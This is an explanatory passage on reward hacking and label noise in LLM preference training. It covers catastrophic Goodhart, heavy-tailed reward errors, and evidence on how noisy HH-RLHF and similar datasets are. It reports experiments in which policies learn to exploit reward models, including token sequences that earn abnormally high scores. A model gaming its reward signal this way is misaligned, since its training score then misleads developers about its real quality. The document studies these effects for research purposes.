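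| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | Heavy tail, original probability $t^{-3}$ | Light tail, original probability $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With a heavy tail, more extreme answers give the same increase in score for almost no penalty. True quality barely changes, because the policy hardly ever gives these answers. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for a policy that has an excellent score but is no more useful than the model it started from. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.

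If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering the penalty can raise true quality without limit. Both the light tails and the independence matter. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the reward model is perfectly accurate for very good and very bad answers but makes large, normally distributed errors on answers of average quality. The highest scores then go mostly to overrated average answers, even though the errors are light-tailed and have a mean of zero at every level of quality.

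The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. Reinforcement learning also uses only answers the policy has generated, and the policy may never generate an answer with a probability of one in a billion. The problem can't occur when the reward is bounded, as it is with rewards of 0 and 1.

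### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. Its scores for random tokens gave less clear evidence. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. However, 16,000 samples give little information about one-in-a-billion answers, and a better search might find higher scores.

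Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10. This keeps the answers in the same order but makes high scores far more extreme. For example, the eighth power turns scores of 0.5 and 2 into 0.004 and 256. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and measured quality with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, the training score kept rising while quality first rose and then collapsed.

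GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not prevent this. In a group of eight, it limits any answer's advantage to 2.65, however high the score. But one extremely high score gives the other seven answers almost the same negative advantage, so the policy learns little about which of them is better.

Quality was much more stable with a Rényi penalty, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more than KL does. With a Rényi penalty of order 2, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold. Under KL, the factor grows exponentially with the reward. An answer 1,000 units above the threshold therefore gets 1,000 times the multiplier of an answer 1 unit above it. With a KL penalty of strength 1, it would get about $e^{999}$ times the multiplier. However, Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty strength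 throughout, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues let a policy attack a reward model by passing the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, although the two models had different vocabularies. The policy learned to produce sequences with abnormally high scores, and the scores became more heavy-tailed under a KL penalty than under a Rényi penalty. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore produce heavier tails once a policy learns to exploit its weaknesses. But this attack is very different from ordinary training, and neither of their experiments varied the share of wrong preference labels. It remains unknown whether noisy labels make reward errors more heavy-tailed.

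### Comparison with DPO

Gradient drift persists with a reward model, because the reward model learns from the same labels. Shared biases are more dangerous than under DPO, because the policy can keep generating new answers that exploit them. This fits the earlier finding that PPO increased format bias more than a single round of DPO.

A reward model probably offers more protection than DPO against overconfidence in individual labels. When DPO memorises a flipped label, it directly changes the probabilities of the two answers, whereas a reward model's error affects the policy only when the policy generates one of those answers or something similar. Likelihood displacement is also less of a risk, because the reward model scores whatever text the policy starts to favour, though this helps only if it gives bad text a low score. Even a perfect reward model does not by itself preserve variety,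 as Xiao and colleagues showed.

The effect of outlier labels depends on whether the reward model generalises from them. A single wrong label about an unusual poem may hardly affect the scores it gives other texts. But if a few wrong labels lead it to overrate a common phrase, the policy will use that phrase more often and be rewarded for it each time. The policy can therefore make the reward model's errors more frequent during training, whereas in DPO the number of wrong labels stays fixed.

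## Studies of real preference datasets

Papers on robust preference optimisation often give a noise rate of 20% to 40% for real data. Nobody has the true preferences to check this against, so researchers compare the recorded labels with another judgement, such as a second annotator's choice, a reward model's scores or a careful relabelling. These comparisons measure different things, and none gives the flip rate directly.

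### Why disagreement is not an error rate

Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two annotators each mislabel 15% of pairs independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$$

The two annotators therefore disagree on 25.5% of pairs, although each mislabels only 15%. In general, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ produces a disagreement rate of $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is almost double the error rate when errors are rare.

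The same 74.5% agreement can arise without any errors. If 85% of raters truly prefer one answer in each pair and the rest prefer the other, two randomly chosen raters will agree 74.5% of the time. Labels can also be wrong when agreement is high. Two raters who always pick the longer answer agree on every pair, even if the shorter answer is better in 40% of them.

An early version of the ROPO paper, *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compares the labels in the TL;DR summary dataset with the choices of human annotators, who judged 200 pairs, and two language models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max, which judged 1,000. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%. Liang and colleagues treat disagreement as noise, so they put the noise level at about 25–45%.

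That translation is roughly correct if one of the two judges never makes a mistake. If both make mistakes independently and at the same rate, the same agreement implies that each judge errs 14% to 31% of the time. These error rates are lower still if some of the disagreement is a matter of taste.

### Where the 25% for HH-RLHF comes from

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) is one primary source for the claim that over 25% of HH-RLHF is unreliable. The researchers took eight of the best reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark, and counted how many gave the higher score to the answer the human rater preferred.

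| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpful dialogues | Harmless dialogues | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The top two rows add up to 25.8%, so the figure counts labels that most of the reward models contradict. It depends heavily on the cut-off. It would be 7% if it counted only labels that all eight models contradict, and 63% if it counted every label that at least one contradicts.

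Three members of the research group then relabelled 160 of the pairs. They could also mark both responses as good or both as bad, and they explained their choices. Some of the original labels were plainly mistaken. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the preferred answer suggested asking the dog, while the rejected one suggested a bed and toys. The table shows the sources of the problem that Yeh and colleagues identified in three groups of pairs, as percentages of each group.

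| Source of the problem | All eight models and the relabellers contradict the label | Both answers are bad | Relabellers disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear labelling mistake | 64 | 0 | 2 |
| Question of taste | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Different criteria | 6 | 25 | 29 |
| Different thresholds | 6 | 0 | 37 |
| Harmful advice in both answers | 9 | 39 | 0 |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9 | 36 | 4 |

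Raters might disagree about whether a quick answer is better than a clarifying question because they use different criteria. They might also agree that two answers are weak but, because their thresholds differ, disagree about whether one counts as helpful.

Clear mistakes make up 64% of the first group, which is at most 7.1% of the dataset, so these mistakes account for less than 5% of all labels. The labels that only some of the reward models contradict may include further mistakes.

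The relabellers preferred the originally rejected answer in 25% of the 160 pairs. The rate for the full dataset is probably well below that, so this result may not confirm the headline figure. The sample contained 40 pairs from each level of agreement, and a quarter of it therefore came from labels that all eight models contradict, compared with 7% of the full dataset.

AI judges can also label inconsistently. Yeh and colleagues note that GPT-4 may choose each of two subtly different answers about half the time. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) has GPT-4 relabel entries in HH-RLHF four times and uses this variation to find the ambiguous ones.

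Human relabelling can change many labels without changing the trained model much. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a new round of human annotation for WildGuardMix, a dataset of single prompts marked as safe or harmful, rather than preference pairs. The new annotators changed 27.5% of the labels. A classifier trained on the new labels had an F1 score of 0.811, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the old labels. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The small gain is weak evidence that many of the changes concerned borderline prompts. Correcting plain mistakes might have raised the score more, although a classifier can also average out many random errors.

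### Errors that lean one way

Real labels also have consistent biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which was used to train several leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

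If jargon alone caused the 54.4% preference, which is close to neutral, the best DPO policy at a beta of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the jargon-filled answer by about 6. The percentages may also have other causes, since an answer with a list may be more complete than one without.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The preference models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the structure pairs, so people mostly preferred the more structured version too. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed on more than half of the pairs.

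Training appears to turn weak patterns in the data into stronger preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version lost reduced the rate at which models contradicted the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also cut the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Preference data can therefore change such leanings, but some of them may predate it, because reward models start as language models that may already favour certain styles.

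These leanings also cast doubt on the 25% figure for HH-RLHF. If several reward models favour jargon, they will all disagree with a rater who correctly chose the plainer answer. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* reports that human preference scores cover most kinds of error fairly well but underweight factual accuracy. Several human raters can therefore also agree on a fluent answer and all overlook the same false claim.

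### Raters who contradict themselves

When one person judges the same thing twice, differences between people can't explain any disagreement between the two judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeated judgements in two datasets. In PRISM, people score models' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people score from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a prompt helpfully.

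In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in PRISM, the same person gave scores that differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts contained the same request in different words, and the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

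Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, which they matched by prompt similarity. PRISM users often score several models' answers to the same prompt, so many of these inconsistencies may only reflect differences between the answers.

Their most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

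$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of the rater's scores}}$$

They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority judgement on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% may combine the two counts, since 28 prompts are 18.7% of the 150 in PluriHarms. Filtering out the less consistent half would then have changed only 11% of the majority judgements.

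The more consistent raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the combined judgement towards leniency, rather than adding neutral noise.

However, a reliable rater can also have a high ratio. Suppose half of the prompts in every theme are dangerous and half are harmless. If a careful rater gives the dangerous ones 90 and the harmless ones 10, their scores vary as much within each theme as overall, so the ratio is about 1. A careless rater who gives every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 10 has a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge each request on its details.

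The raters scored single prompts, so the 18.6% is also not a flip rate for preference pairs. A rater who scores everything 13 points lower than others still ranks any two items in the same order, so general leniency would cancel out in a comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

Developers could measure self-consistency in their own data fairly cheaply by repeating some items. In one example from the paper, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. A rater who makes random slips on 15% of comparisons will repeat an earlier choice 74.5% of the time, by the same formula as for two annotators. But the test won't detect a rater who always prefers the longer answer, because that rater's choices will be perfectly consistent. Screening raters by demographic or psychological traits would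 not work well, because these traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

### Removing suspect pairs

Fujisawa and colleagues based their estimate of about 25% contamination in HH-RLHF on Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained using Hölder-DPO, the loss that largely ignores strongly contradicted labels. They say this estimate agrees with earlier findings, but some of those are counts of something else, such as labels that reward models contradict.

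The estimate also depends on the method's gamma setting. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in the film-review task, the default gamma of 2 gave an estimate of 24% and a gamma of 8 gave 44%. With the default, 93% of the pairs that the method flagged had been flipped, but it found only about 55% of the flipped pairs. If it behaves the same way on HH-RLHF, an estimate of 25% could correspond to a much higher true rate. But the method also counts honest minority votes as contamination, which raises the estimate.

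They then removed the flagged pairs from HH-RLHF and trained policies on the rest. Win rates, as judged by the small model GPT-4.1 nano, improved for every loss they tested. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data, so Hölder-DPO may be more useful as a filter than as a training loss.

Two of the removed examples raise doubts about whether the filter found real labelling errors. In one, a user asks how to take cocaine, both answers offer help, and the rater preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call this a flipped label because the other answer is more helpful, but HH-RLHF also contains labels for harmlessness, and the rater's choice was reasonable by that standard. Many correct harmlessness labels will look like mistakes when judged against a policy that has mainly learned to be helpful.

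In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the preferred answers and then trained it with DPO, using either the original or the cleaned data for both stages. For some of the methods, the table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained models' answers.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
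|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs if GPT-4o contradicts the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs if most of six reward models do | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip labels if most of the six do | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs if all six do | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
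| Keep only the most diverse 6,000 prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing the pairs where most of the six reward models disagreed with the label gave the highest average score on every dataset. A reward model also scored the results, so this may be partly because reward models tend to rate responses similarly.

Some of the differences are hard to explain by label errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models contradicted lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27. The majority rule removes all of those pairs and more, yet it raised the score to 8.48. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the policy that scored 3.27 still won or tied against the policy trained on uncleaned data 52.5% of the time. The two measures therefore differ on how much harm the cleaning did, and some of the large differences may come from unstable training.

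Yeh and colleagues also designed a method for cleaning the data, based on the sources of unreliability they had found. With GPT-4 as the judge, a policy trained on their cleaned version of HH-RLHF won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original. Counting ties inflates the figure. Two equally good policies that tie on 20% of prompts would each have a win-or-tie rate of 60%.

### Weighting annotators

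If a dataset contains several people's votes on each pair, developers can give more weight to reliable annotators instead of deleting data. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate each annotator's reliability, infer the most likely true preference, and give pairs with strong consensus more weight in training. They report less noise in the data and better results than common RLHF baselines.

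A simple calculation shows how such weighting can overrule a majority. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and chooses answer A, while two others, who are each right 60% of the time, choose B. If their errors are independent and neither answer was more likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

so A is better with a probability of 80%.

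An annotator's reliability is hard to estimate without knowing the right answers. Methods based on agreement between annotators give a low reliability score to anyone who often disagrees with the others, whether because of carelessness, expertise or different values. Showing annotators the same item twice helps to identify carelessness, because a person with unusual but stable preferences will usually give the same answer both times.

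### Hard examples, ties and minority views

A filter that removes contested pairs mostly removes pairs that aren't labelling mistakes. Among the pairs on which the relabellers of HH-RLHF disagreed, 94% of the problems came from taste, criteria or thresholds, and only 2% were clear labelling mistakes. A model may also have the most to learn from these pairs, since obvious judgements take few examples to learn.

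Other disagreements reflect stable differences between people. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed, reports that models adapted to individual raters predicted those raters' judgements much better than models of the consensus did. Personalisation would help little if most disagreement were random. Part of the improvement could come from simple habits, such as a tendency to give high scores, but these are also more stable than random noise.

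Developers can record the disagreement as a soft label. If three raters split two to one, a soft label of 67% gives a target margin of 0.69 under the soft-label version of cDPO. A filter would discard the pair, and a hard majority label would set an infinite target. Soft labels also work well when raters have no real preference. If raters choose at random between two greetings, their votes average out to 50%, which gives a target margin of 0.

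Averaging votes into a soft label still loses track of who preferred what. Suppose 70% of users want brief answers and 30% want detailed ones. A soft label of 70% records the split correctly, but a single policy trained on it will lean towards brevity for everyone. To adapt to each group, developers need to keep the individual votes and some information about the voters.

Relabelling cannot fix a pair in which both answers are bad. In one HH-RLHF dialogue, a user planning to rob a neighbour asks whether to go late at night, and both answers offer advice. A hard label would mark one piece of burglary advice as better than the other, and a tie would mark them as equally good. A developer would have to add a better answer, such as a refusal, or remove the pair. Removing a pair can therefore make sense even when the rater made no mistake.

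### Do gains after cleaning show that the labels were wrong?

An improvement after cleaning shows only that the smaller dataset worked better in that test. The two prompt filters in Yeh and Li's comparison did not use the labels, yet they raised the average score on three of the four datasets. Their gains must come from something other than detecting wrong labels, such as better prompts or a different amount of training. A label-based filter can have the same effects, because the pairs it removes may also have poor prompts or two bad answers.

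Flipping the suspect labels is a more direct test. Suppose a share $w$ of these labels is wrong and the pairs are otherwise alike. At the start of training, when every pair has the same weight, the suspect pairs' net contribution to the gradient in the correct direction is proportional to $1-2w$ if developers keep the labels, 0 if they remove the pairs and $2w-1$ if they flip the labels. If 80% of the suspect labels are wrong, these values are −0.6, 0 and 0.6. Flipping should therefore work better than removal whenever more than half of the suspect labels are wrong.

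Yeh and Li compared removing suspect labels with flipping them, using five detection methods on four datasets. Removal gave the higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons. This suggests that many of the suspect labels were not simply reversed and that a large share may have been close to arbitrary. However, flipping a label also changed which answer the model imitated during the initial fine-tuning, which may have affected the scores.

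Better evidence would come from asking several people to relabel both the removed pairs and a random sample of the remaining ones, without telling them which pairs had been removed. Training a second policy after removing the same number of pairs at random would show how much of the gain came from having less data.
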